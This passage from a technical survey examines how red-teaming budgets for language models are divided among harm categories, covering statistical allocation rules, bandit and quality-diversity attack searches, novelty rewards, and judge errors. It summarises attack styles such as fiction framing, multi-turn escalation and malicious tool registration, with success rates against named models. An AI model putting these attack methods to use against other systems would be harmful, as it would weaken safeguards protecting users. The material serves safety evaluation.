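*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that testers can reach the same split one test at a time. One more test in a category reduces the variance by *w*_c² *p*_c(1 − *p*_c) / (*n*_c(*n*_c + 1)). Giving each new test to the category with the largest reduction produces the best split at every budget size.

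If some tests cost more than others, the developer should also divide each category's share by the square root of its cost per test. Suppose self-harm tests cost four times as much as the others because clinicians had to judge the answers. Relative to the other categories, self-harm would then get half as many tests as it would if all tests cost the same.

### Which rule suits which goal

Neyman allocation is best for estimating the average, but in this example it isn't much better than equal shares. Matching its precision would take about 1,090 tests with equal shares and about 1,300 with shares by use.

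To find the worst category, a developer has to measure every category well enough to compare them, so equal shares are a sensible start. Three categories this far apart are easy to rank, but with the 44 categories that Xie and colleagues used, 1,000 tests allow only about 23 per category. At that sample size, a measured failure rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A developer could instead divide half the budget equally, which gives each category about 11 tests, and then run 50 more in each of the ten that look worst. It should judge those ten by the new tests alone, because some will have looked bad in the first round by chance.

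A developer who only wants to find as many failures as possible, perhaps as training examples, would put all 1,000 tests into self-harm and expect 400 failures. The developer would learn nothing about fraud or harassment, and the raw failure rate would be 40%, more than five times the true average. Of the four rules in the table, only dividing tests by share of use gives a raw rate that matches the average. Under the others, the developer has to calculate each category's rate separately and weight it by use to get the average.

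Dividing the budget by severity suits a developer that most wants to avoid missing a grave failure, but it ignores how often users make each kind of request. Multiplying *w*_c by the severity score before applying Neyman's formula accounts for both. The split is then 175, 214 and 611, which gives the most precise estimate of total harm rather than of the number of failures.

This makes the severity scores very influential, but they are often little more than guesses. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

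### When the failure rates are unknown

Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so a developer can first estimate them with a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a method that does this when checking whether a model's outputs are correct. The method takes ten outputs from every group, estimates how variable each group is, and uses the estimates to divide the rest of the budget.

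If the model's true failure rate on fraud is 2%, it has an 82% chance of passing all ten pilot tests. The estimated variability for fraud would then be zero, and the formula would assign it no more tests, even though fraud makes up 70% of harmful use. To avoid this, the method adds half a failure and half a pass to each group's results, so no failures in ten tests gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. If the pilot also found one harassment failure and four self-harm failures, the final split would be roughly 546 tests for fraud, 263 for harassment and 191 for self-harm. The estimate of the overall failure rate would be almost as precise as with Neyman's ideal split.

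Taking a small pilot at face value can make the final estimates much less accurate. Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35% and compared several rules with an ideal Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. Equal shares gave a squared error 36% to 49% larger than the ideal, depending on the budget. A two-stage rule that used its pilot estimates without adjustment had 4 to 38 times the ideal error. A greedy rule, which updated its estimates after every test and always allocated by them, had 5 to 79 times the ideal error.

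Their own method avoids this by treating each group's variance as uncertain. After a pilot, it keeps a probability distribution over each group's variance and draws one value from each. It calculates how much another test in each group would help if those values were true, tests the group where it would help most, and updates that group's distribution. A group with few tests has a wide distribution, so the method sometimes draws a high value for it and tests it again.

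This method stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the same simulation, and within about 8% on real data about a text classifier's mistakes on online comments. Equal shares were 1% to 21% worse than the ideal on the real data, so they are a fairly safe choice for a developer that wants a simple method.

Another option is to use a weaker model to predict which tests will be informative. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer every question ten times, then grouped the questions by how much its ten answers to each one differed. The method saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget compared with random sampling at the same precision.

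The method added 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation so that predictable groups would not get too few tests. Since the estimate can't exceed 0.5, no group could get more than about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another. Much of the saving may therefore come from sorting the questions into groups, not from dividing the tests very unequally. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, reasoning and image understanding, not harmful requests.

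Adaptive methods help less when a model behaves almost the same way on every prompt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) adapted how many times it repeated each prompt. On agent benchmarks, the greedy version of its method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than an even split. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, adaptation helped little because nearly all the prompts produced the same refusal behaviour.

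### Following the failures

Other adaptive methods are designed to find failures rather than estimate a rate. They treat red-teaming as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an entry in a red-teaming competition, treated each attack strategy as a machine and each successful attack as a payout. Its baseline used the strategies in turn.

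The machines can also be kinds of risk. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, used 12 risk categories and a method called Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. For each category, count the tests so far, *n*, and the failures found, *f*.
2. Draw a random failure rate for each category from a Beta distribution with parameters *f* + 1 and *n* − *f* + 1. This distribution covers everything from 0 to 1 for an untested category and narrows around the observed rate as tests accumulate.
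3. Choose the category with the highest draw.
4. Have a model write an attack in that category, judge the answer, and update the counts.

The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CART found higher failure rates than replaying stored prompts did for every model that had a baseline for comparison.

This doesn't show that choosing categories adaptively helped, because CART also had a model rewrite the prompts, while the baseline sent them unchanged. In a separate experiment with 49 combinations of attacker and judge, the choice of attacker accounted for 74% of the variation in failure rates. A fairer comparison would use the same attacker in both tests, dividing the budget among categories adaptively in one and equally in the other.

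*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applied every allocation rule to the same 824 recorded trials to isolate the effect of allocation. In these trials, an AI agent handled 70 airline customer-service scenarios, each scored for severity from 1 (looking up information) to 5 (an irreversible action). The researchers multiplied each Thompson draw by the scenario's severity, so the method favoured scenarios where failure was both likely and severe.

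With 50 trials, the best version found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% for equal shares. A simpler rule that mostly chose the scenario with the highest severity times observed failure rate reached 82%. With 700 trials, the adaptive rules reached nearly 100% and equal shares reached 81%. Adaptive allocation therefore helped most when the budget was small, at least for this agent in this setting.

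### How easy successes attract the budget

The airline score counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same scenario, so fifty failures in a handful of scenarios could score as well as failures in fifty different ones. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

In CART's tests of AI agents, much of the budget went to attacks that register a malicious tool for the agent to use. These attacks worked well, so the system kept trying variants of them. It required each new attack to differ from earlier ones in details such as setting, language or role, but that only varies the attacks within a category and doesn't move effort to other categories.

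Thompson sampling can abandon a category quickly. Suppose there are only two categories, and ten fraud tests have found no failures while 100 self-harm tests have found 40. The method will then choose fraud about once in 200 rounds, even though ten clean results are weak evidence of safety.

The definition of a failure also affects where testing effort goes. CART's list of failures includes invented facts, over-refusal and false claims about a model's identity, as well as jailbreaks. In tests that started from standard benchmarks of harmful requests, the other problems had high failure rates, while jailbreaks had one of the lowest. If every failure is rewarded equally, testing will tend to drift away from harmful requests towards problems that are easier to find.

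The same problem occurs outside bandit methods. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for AI agents, combines nine kinds of risk with twelve attack strategies, which makes 108 pairings. Without guidance, its attack generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings. The system counters this by keeping a running count of the attacks collected for each pairing.

Morikawa and colleagues recommend running a minimum number of tests for every group and publishing how many each received. Developers could also reward only the first few failures of each type, or keep separate budgets for estimating failure rates and looking for weaknesses. With 1,000 tests, for example, a developer might divide 600 among kinds of harm in fixed shares to estimate failure rates and use the other 400 to look for weaknesses. It should calculate the rates from the first 600 alone. Maji and Ghose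 Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few tests should be considered unexamined rather than proven safe.

### Weighting failures by real use

Benchmarks usually report how often a model fails when someone makes a harmful request, but not how often anyone does. Yu and colleagues propose combining the two:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the formula:

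| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The paper's appendix gives a refusal rate of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, so the main table seems to have swapped the refusal rates and the results between these two rows, but not the prevalences. With the appendix's refusal rates, the results are 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content. The model would then fail on sexual content about ten times as often as on violence, whereas the main table suggests the reverse.

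The correction strengthens the argument for considering prevalence, because the two refusal rates are similar but the exposures are very different. The numbers are still rough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample of users, and its requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the benchmark's. The formula also counts safe answers that aren't refusals as failures.

Dividing tests in proportion to these frequencies would be a mistake for a developer worried about serious harm. Under the corrected figures, about 900 of 1,000 tests would go to sexual content, 94 to violence, five to hate and one to self-harm. This split would be reasonable only if all failures were equally bad. One self-harm failure would have to be about 1,000 times as harmful as one sexual-content failure for the two categories to matter equally. That isn't implausible, because a self-harm failure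 might contribute to a death.

Yu and colleagues extend the formula by also multiplying by severity, because a rare catastrophe can matter more than a frequent mild harm. For example, they estimate the yearly cost of copyright violations for a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year by multiplying the number of queries by the frequency of jailbreak attempts, the model's failure rate, the chance of a lawsuit and the size of a typical award. The result is roughly $10,000.

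The typical award in that calculation is $31,591, but awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions. The researchers averaged them on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed amounts, the ordinary average and the expected cost would both be about 13 times higher. A few very large losses can therefore account for most of the expected harm, even when typical losses are small.

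Prevalence also depends on who uses the product. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health difficulties. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assumed that its platform had a 59% share of these users, compared with 3% for Claude's. These are illustrative estimates of exposure, not counts of teenagers harmed.

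### Estimating how many findings will be new

All these rules divide tests among harms that somebody has already listed. A red team can also use its findings to estimate how often it will come across something new. Suppose it has 200 findings and has sorted them by type without a fixed list, and 14 of them are of a type that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is

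number of types seen once / number of findings = 14/200 = 7%

The reason is that if the 200 findings were put in a random order, the last one would be of a new type only if none of the other 199 shared its type. This is true of 14 of the 200 findings, so the last one has a 14 in 200 chance of being new, and the next finding should have about the same chance.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and largely credited the idea to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to software testing, where it estimates the chance that a user will encounter a bug that testers haven't seen.

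On average, the estimate is slightly too high because it describes the chance that the 200th finding was new, and by the 201st there is a little less left to discover. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas found an average estimate of 29.3%, compared with a true chance of 27.7%. The estimate was below the true value in 47% of the individual simulations, so what they call an upper bound is one only on average.

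A single estimate can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest error to expect at a chosen level of confidence. With 200 findings and 95% confidence, that limit is about 36 percentage points in either direction. The actual error is usually smaller because the formula has to hold for any mix of types, but 7% is still only a best guess. Reducing the limit to 5 points would take more than 10,000 findings.

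The estimate also applies only if the red team keeps searching in the same way. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast reports from users with fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to software. The same calculation describes what the next user will encounter when it is based on user reports, and what the program will find next when it is based on fuzzing. Neither result covers areas where nobody looks. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, so even an estimate of zero wouldn't have meant that their code was safe.

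Repeated attacks make the estimate misleadingly low. If someone rewords each of the 14 one-off attacks and records the successes as new findings, no type appears only once, and the estimate falls to zero. Adaptive methods that build on earlier successes can have the same effect. Dividing findings into finer types usually raises the estimate, because more types then appear only once. To get a useful estimate, a red team should therefore fix its sorting rules in advance and draw its findings from independent attempts.

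### Finding harms outside the list

Testers can look for unlisted harms by reserving part of the budget for open exploration, in which attackers have no assigned category. The reserve may have to be larger than expected. If one attempt in ten produces a finding and 7% of findings are of a new type, 100 attempts will produce an average of 0.7 findings of a new type. At that rate, repeating the same kind of search finds new harms slowly, so the reserve is probably better spent on people, languages and uses that earlier exercises left out.

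The organisers of the NIST exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe invited ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, but gave them fixed scenarios. Organisers would make better use of such a group's varied expertise by letting it choose its own targets part of the time and rewarding the first report of each new kind of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest permanent portals through which outsiders could submit findings and receive credit. Benchmark maintainers would check the submissions and add them to later versions.

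Incident reports can reveal harms that happen without any attack, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, but they are a poor guide to how common a harm is. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a bug report shows that someone filed it, not how many users encountered the bug. If a database merges duplicates, every type appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is always 100% and therefore meaningless.

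Incident reports also miss harms that victims don't notice or can't trace. A restaurant owner who loses customers to a rival's fake reviews may never learn that a chatbot wrote them.

Developers can look for such harms in records of real use. Yu and colleagues recommend sampling real conversations and grouping the model's answers by similarity, instead of relying only on labels chosen in advance. They cite a study in which some harmless-looking prompts produced harmful answers and fell into the same groups as known unsafe requests. Sorting the prompts by how harmful they looked would have missed these cases.

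At least part of the sample should be random, so that filters for known harms don't determine everything that gets examined. Privacy limits how much developers can examine and how much they can share.

Random sampling is also inefficient for rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in a million, a developer would need to examine about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Dangerous answers about pathogens might be that rare, so red-teamers still need to test for such harms deliberately.

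## Automated attack search that is made to cover many harms

An automated attacker that is rewarded only for success will find an attack that works and repeat it. Running it for longer therefore won't reach neglected harms, even though a program can write thousands of attacks in the time a person takes to write one.

### How an attacker collapses

Developers often train attackers with reinforcement learning. In a common version, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and the training program compares each attack with the rest of its group. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used groups of 16. If *r*ᵢ is 1 when attack *i* succeeds and 0 when it fails, *r̄* is the group's average and *σ* is its standard deviation, the attack's weight in training is

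*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes text like the successes more likely. The weights are the same whether the four successes are four different ideas or one idea repeated four times.

A small advantage can compound over rounds of training. Suppose an attacker starts by using two tactics equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. If each round multiplies the ratio of the first tactic's use to the second's by 60/50, or 1.2, the first will make up 86% of attacks after ten rounds and 99% after 24, even though the second still works half the time.

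Tava saw a similar pattern in three runs in which one open model attacked another and both kept learning. Tava measured variety with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent similar texts as nearby points. After 24 updates to the attacker, the average distance between attacks on the same request had shrunk by 37% to 39%, and the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% by the end.

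The defender was one possible cause, because a model that learns to refuse some attacks leaves fewer that work, which might force the attacker to narrow its approach. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by keeping the defender fixed. The attacker then lost variety sooner, with half gone within 12 updates, compared with 11% when the defender kept learning. After 24 updates, both attackers had lost nearly half.

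By then, at least 80% of the attacks in both conditions began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so loss of effectiveness doesn't explain why the attackers dropped them. Each condition had only one run, so the timing is uncertain, but the collapse clearly doesn't require a defender that learns.

Tava assigned the requests, so these attackers could narrow only the range of methods they used. An attacker that also chooses the harm has the same incentive to drop harms that models reliably refuse to help with.

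### Writing tests from the top down

One remedy is to use a taxonomy, rather than the attacker's choice, to determine which harms are tested. The developer has a language model divide each category in the taxonomy into narrower topics, then generates tests for every topic. For example, the model might divide fake reviews into reviews of restaurants, hotels and dentists.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, built HARM, a system that generates test questions across many kinds of harm. They started with eight broad categories and used GPT-4 to help expand them into 71 areas, 274 groups and 2,255 specific terms, following the structure of an existing taxonomy of social bias. Another model then wrote questions about these terms in six styles, such as role play and false premises. The program selected terms with few questions so far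 more often, to spread the final set of about 128,000 questions evenly, at an average of about 57 per term.

Earlier red-teaming attention still affected the tests. HARM took the examples for the model to imitate from attacks by Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers that mentioned the term, and GPT-4 wrote an example only when there was no match. Topics the crowdworkers had neglected were therefore more likely to depend on examples written by GPT-4.

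Zhang and colleagues tested six open models on 24,250 of the questions. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-2-7B-Chat was the safest overall, with a score of 86.9, but its scores ranged from 97.0 for unethical behaviour to 76.2 for environmental and social issues. Zephyr was much less safe than Llama on crime (65.7 compared with 96.5) but safer on misinformation (84.3 compared with 79.3). The researchers suspect that the models' training data explain such differences, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

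HARM can also continue each question into a conversation of several turns. Over five turns, four of the six models gave steadily less safe answers. Only the opening questions are spread evenly across kinds of harm, because the follow-ups come from an attacker model trained on the crowdworkers' conversations.

In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had a model divide the 32 categories from Tedeschi and colleagues' *ALERT* into 320 topics. They then added an intermediate step, in which a model without safety training wrote articles, blog posts and other texts about each topic. Another model extracted harmful requests from these texts, producing about 51,000 prompts. The texts can include details that no taxonomy lists, such as the separate steps of a crime.

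According to the paper's summary, these prompts broke through models' defences in more than 27 of 32 sub-categories and more than 58 of 279 finer topics. The first figure is for a version of GPT-4 and the second is for Llama-3-8B, which failed in 29 of the 32 sub-categories.

It would be easy to conclude that Llama-3-8B had weak spots in nearly every category but was safe on most topics within them. The figures don't show this, because Kumar and colleagues counted a category as broken if even one prompt succeeded. They sent each model 3,000 prompts, or about 94 per sub-category and 11 per finer topic. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent tries is

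1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails on 2.1% of prompts on every topic. With 94 prompts per sub-category, the chance of at least one failure is 86%, so about 28 of the 32 sub-categories would count as broken. With 11 prompts per topic, the chance is 21%, so about 58 of the 279 topics would count as broken. A model that is equally safe on every topic would therefore produce almost the same results as Llama-3-8B.

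Each topic was tested only 11 times, so a topic with no failures isn't necessarily safe either. The figures are more useful for comparing models, since each model received the same number of prompts. GPT-4o failed at least once on 63% of the finer topics, compared with 21% for Llama-3-8B.

### Searching a grid of harms and styles

Top-down generation spreads tests across harms, but it doesn't by itself adapt them to a particular model's weaknesses. Quality-diversity search does both by looking for the strongest attack in each of many categories. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought this approach to the red-teaming of language models. Their main experiment used a grid with ten harm categories along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

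1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and choose a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. Have a model rewrite the prompt for the new cell's harm, then for its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target model. A judge model compares the answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt, and the search keeps the prompt that led to the more harmful answer.

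The search might turn a fraud prompt disguised as a story into a harassment prompt written in slang. Successes in one category can therefore help the search in another, but a new prompt can only replace one in its own cell, so prompts for an easy harm can't replace those for a difficult one. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues prevented it from reusing prompts across cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested, and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna. These percentages measure how often the search eventually found an attack that worked. They differ from failure rates in the usual sense because a harm that took one attempt counts the same as a harm that took fifty. Recording the number of attempts for each cell would better show which harms are weakly defended.

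The search can also fill the grid with variations on a few prompts. When the researchers removed the similarity check in step 3, attack success rose to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts in many cells. Overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, out of a maximum of 1.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed Rainbow Teaming to keep every prompt that scores above a threshold, instead of only one per cell. Against the small model Ministral-8B, it produced 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming produced 100. In one comparison, the best prompts from each cell succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. The two methods' prompts were about equally varied in wording. RainbowPlus gives a developer many more examples for each cell, but no additional kinds of harm.

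*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines a grid with reinforcement learning. The grid has 154 cells, one for each pairing of 14 harm categories with 11 styles. QDRT trains several attacker models that specialise in different styles. The reward multiplies the probabilities that the answer is unsafe, that it belongs to the assigned harm category, and that the prompt uses the assigned style, so an attack that elicits the wrong harm gets almost no reward.

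The table shows the share of cells that each method filled for three target models:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same attacker, trained for success | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training for success slightly reduced the attacker's coverage against all three models, which is consistent with collapse. QDRT filled nearly the whole grid, but a cell counts as filled even if its prompt works poorly. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmfulness score across QDRT's filled cells was about 0.69 out of 1.

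The 2026 versions extend the grid to newer kinds of attack. *T-MAP* (2026) searches for attacks on AI agents across eight harm categories and eight styles. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) searches for plans for whole conversations, which may begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. It keeps the harm categories but replaces the fixed list of styles with a measure of how much each plan differs from others in its category, so the search can keep an unusual plan alongside more effective ones.

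On 159 HarmBench requests, EvoFlint's success rate was 98.7% against GPT-4o, 94.3% against Qwen3-32B, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qiao and colleagues say the finished archive shows which harms a model's safety training has and hasn't covered. The archive can show where attacks succeed, but it can't establish that a gap in training is the reason.

Grid search sometimes fills fewer cells than a method that works on one goal at a time. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared it with one such method, PAIR. On Llama-3-8B, grid search filled 63% of cells and PAIR filled 61%. On GPT-OSS-20B, grid search filled only 36% while PAIR filled 63%, but grid search found strong attacks in 146 cells, twice as many as PAIR's 73. Neither found a strong attack on GPT-5-Mini.

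### Rewarding novelty

A third approach changes the reward so that repetition pays less. In its simplest form, the reward is

*R* = *S* + *λN*

where *S* is the attack's success, *N* is its novelty, such as its distance from the most similar earlier attack, and *λ* is the weight given to novelty. Suppose a familiar trick has a success score of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.05, and a new approach has a success score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.6. A meaningless prompt never works but has a novelty of 1. Their rewards are:

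| Weight on novelty (*λ*) | Familiar trick | New approach | Meaningless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.00 |

The new approach scores highest only when the weight *λ* is between about 0.73 and 1.25. With a lower weight the attacker repeats itself, and with a higher one it produces nonsense. A developer won't know this range in advance, and it shifts during training as new approaches become familiar.

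In 2024, Hong and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red-teaming, an early method of this kind. It gives the attacker less reward for attacks that resemble earlier ones. A follow-up, *DiveR-CT* (2024), reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI split the task into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A language model first turned 5,000 harmful requests from a public dataset into specific goals, each with a yes-or-no test of whether the target's answer had met it. The attacker then made several attempts in a row at a given goal, and later attempts earned a higher reward if they differed from earlier ones. The researchers multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so a novel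 attack that failed earned very little.

In one version, they removed the part of each embedding that related to the goals, so that only differences in style counted as novelty. These are the results against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
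| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained with goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained with goals and a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The trained attackers' results are averages over three runs, and the curiosity-driven attacker's success varied greatly between runs. Its attacks also looked fairly uniform to the researchers, despite the variety they had measured.

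The success column counts any answer that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, for any harm. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answers met the assigned goals, the rates were far lower: 0% for the attacker trained for success only, 1% for the curiosity-driven one, 15% for the one trained with goals on single attempts, and 3% for those trained on several attempts. The reward for success averaged the moderation score and the goal test, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the moderation score without meeting the goal. A developer could therefore give an attacker thousands of different harms and get attacks for only a few of them.

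The problem didn't arise in a second task, prompt injection, where the goal test was the only measure of success and the trained attackers met their goals 32% to 42% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast supports a reward like QDRT's, which gives little reward to attacks that don't elicit the assigned harm.

More recently, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reported mixed results from encouraging diversity. In one setup, this slightly reduced success on familiar kinds of attack goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With other settings, encouraging diversity made training fail almost completely.

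Other methods change what counts as novel. *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards differences in strategy as well as in content, and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. *PIPETTE* (2026), which attacks AI agents through prompt injection, reports that attackers can satisfy ordinary diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, so it rewards attacks that use strategies not yet on a list it updates during training. Both methods make attack strategies more varied, but they don't necessarily cover more kinds of harm.

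### Wording, style and kind of harm

Three sets of prompts can look equally varied by one measure and completely different by another:

| Three prompts | Wording | Styles | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews of three restaurants, each requested as part of a story | Varied | 1 | 1 |
| Fake reviews requested in slang, as a story and as a translation | Varied | 3 | 1 |
| Fake reviews, a threat and a school essay, each requested as part of a story | Varied | 1 | 3 |

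Top-down generation mainly measures diversity by the kind of harm. A grid measures it by combinations of harm and style, if its designers include both. Novelty rewards usually measure it by differences in wording or embeddings and, more recently, in strategy. Only the first two methods give each listed harm its own place in the search.

Measures of wording can miss a collapse in variety. Tava also compared the three-word sequences in attacks on the same request, and by this measure variety never moved more than 4% from its starting level, even though the attacks' embeddings became much more similar. But embeddings can overstate the loss of variety, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks grew longer during training. Adjusting for length reduced the measured loss from 45% to 32% in the run where both models learned.

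A developer concerned about neglected harms would probably do best to assign the attacker a harm and reward novelty only within it, much as EvoFlint's archive does. The wording of the attacker's instructions still matters, as Feffer and colleagues found, and so does the budget for each harm. CART, the adaptive system of Zhang and colleagues, tries every risk category once before focusing on those where the model fails.

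### Borrowed lists and fallible judges

People still choose the axes of the grid that the search tries to fill. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), the axes are strategy, encoding and length, with none for kind of harm. The search filled 36 of 216 cells, but even a full grid wouldn't have shown whether it had tried more than one kind of harm.

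Grids that list harms often reuse an existing list. Rainbow Teaming, RainbowPlus and QDRT all took theirs from versions of the taxonomy behind Llama Guard, so using all three would provide less of a cross-check than it seems. QDRT's version puts fraud, theft, drug crimes, unlicensed guns and hacking into a single category of non-violent crimes. All 11 cells in that category could contain prompts about hacking, and the grid would still look full. The list has no category for cheating at school or for sycophancy, though HARM includes cheating under unethical behaviour.

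Judge models can make a search look more successful than it was. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied Rainbow Teaming to cybersecurity, the automatic judge counted every final prompt as a success against all four target models, while human experts counted 80% to 94%. In another test, on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, the attacks elicited 41 according to Llama Guard and seven according to the benchmark's own classifier.

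A long search makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose a model is perfectly safe, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. If the search tries 50 prompts in each cell and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in a cell is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. In a 100-cell grid, about 64 cells would appear to contain a weakness. Testing each stored prompt again with fresh answers and a different judge would remove many of these false successes, but not those caused by mistakes that both judges make.

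The opposite error, in which the judge marks a harmful answer as safe, is harder to correct. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no preset grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text, which could reveal a family of attacks that nobody had listed. But if the judge doesn't recognise a harm, an attack that elicits it scores as a failure, and the search moves on. To find such a harm, someone would have to read a sample of the answers the judge marked as safe.

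## How to train on the findings without leaving gaps

Even when attackers find failures in every kind of harm, training on those failures can concentrate on a few kinds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples. The loss on an example is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the answer it should have given. If 60% of the examples concern fraud and 5% concern cheating at school, fraud has twelve times as much weight in the average as cheating.

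### Equal numbers of examples

The attack dataset in the earlier example has 60 prompts about fraud, 20 about harassment, 15 about privacy and 5 about cheating. A developer could balance it by drawing 25 prompts from each category, which would leave out 35 of the fraud prompts and use every cheating prompt five times. Or the developer could keep all 100 and weight each example in category *i* by 1/(*K* *n*ᵢ), where *K* is the number of categories and *n*ᵢ is the number of examples in category *i*. Each cheating example would then count 12 times as much as each fraud example.

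Five cheating prompts make up a quarter of the training, and the model may learn little beyond those five. Writing new cheating prompts would be better than repeating the same five.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested balancing on Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can erode a model's refusals, and a few added safety examples counteract this. The researchers mixed such examples into 20,000 ordinary ones. They drew them from a pool based on the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, either at random or in equal numbers from each harm category. A scoring model then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 4, averaged over 700 prompts in 14 categories:

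| Safety examples | Drawn at random | Balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

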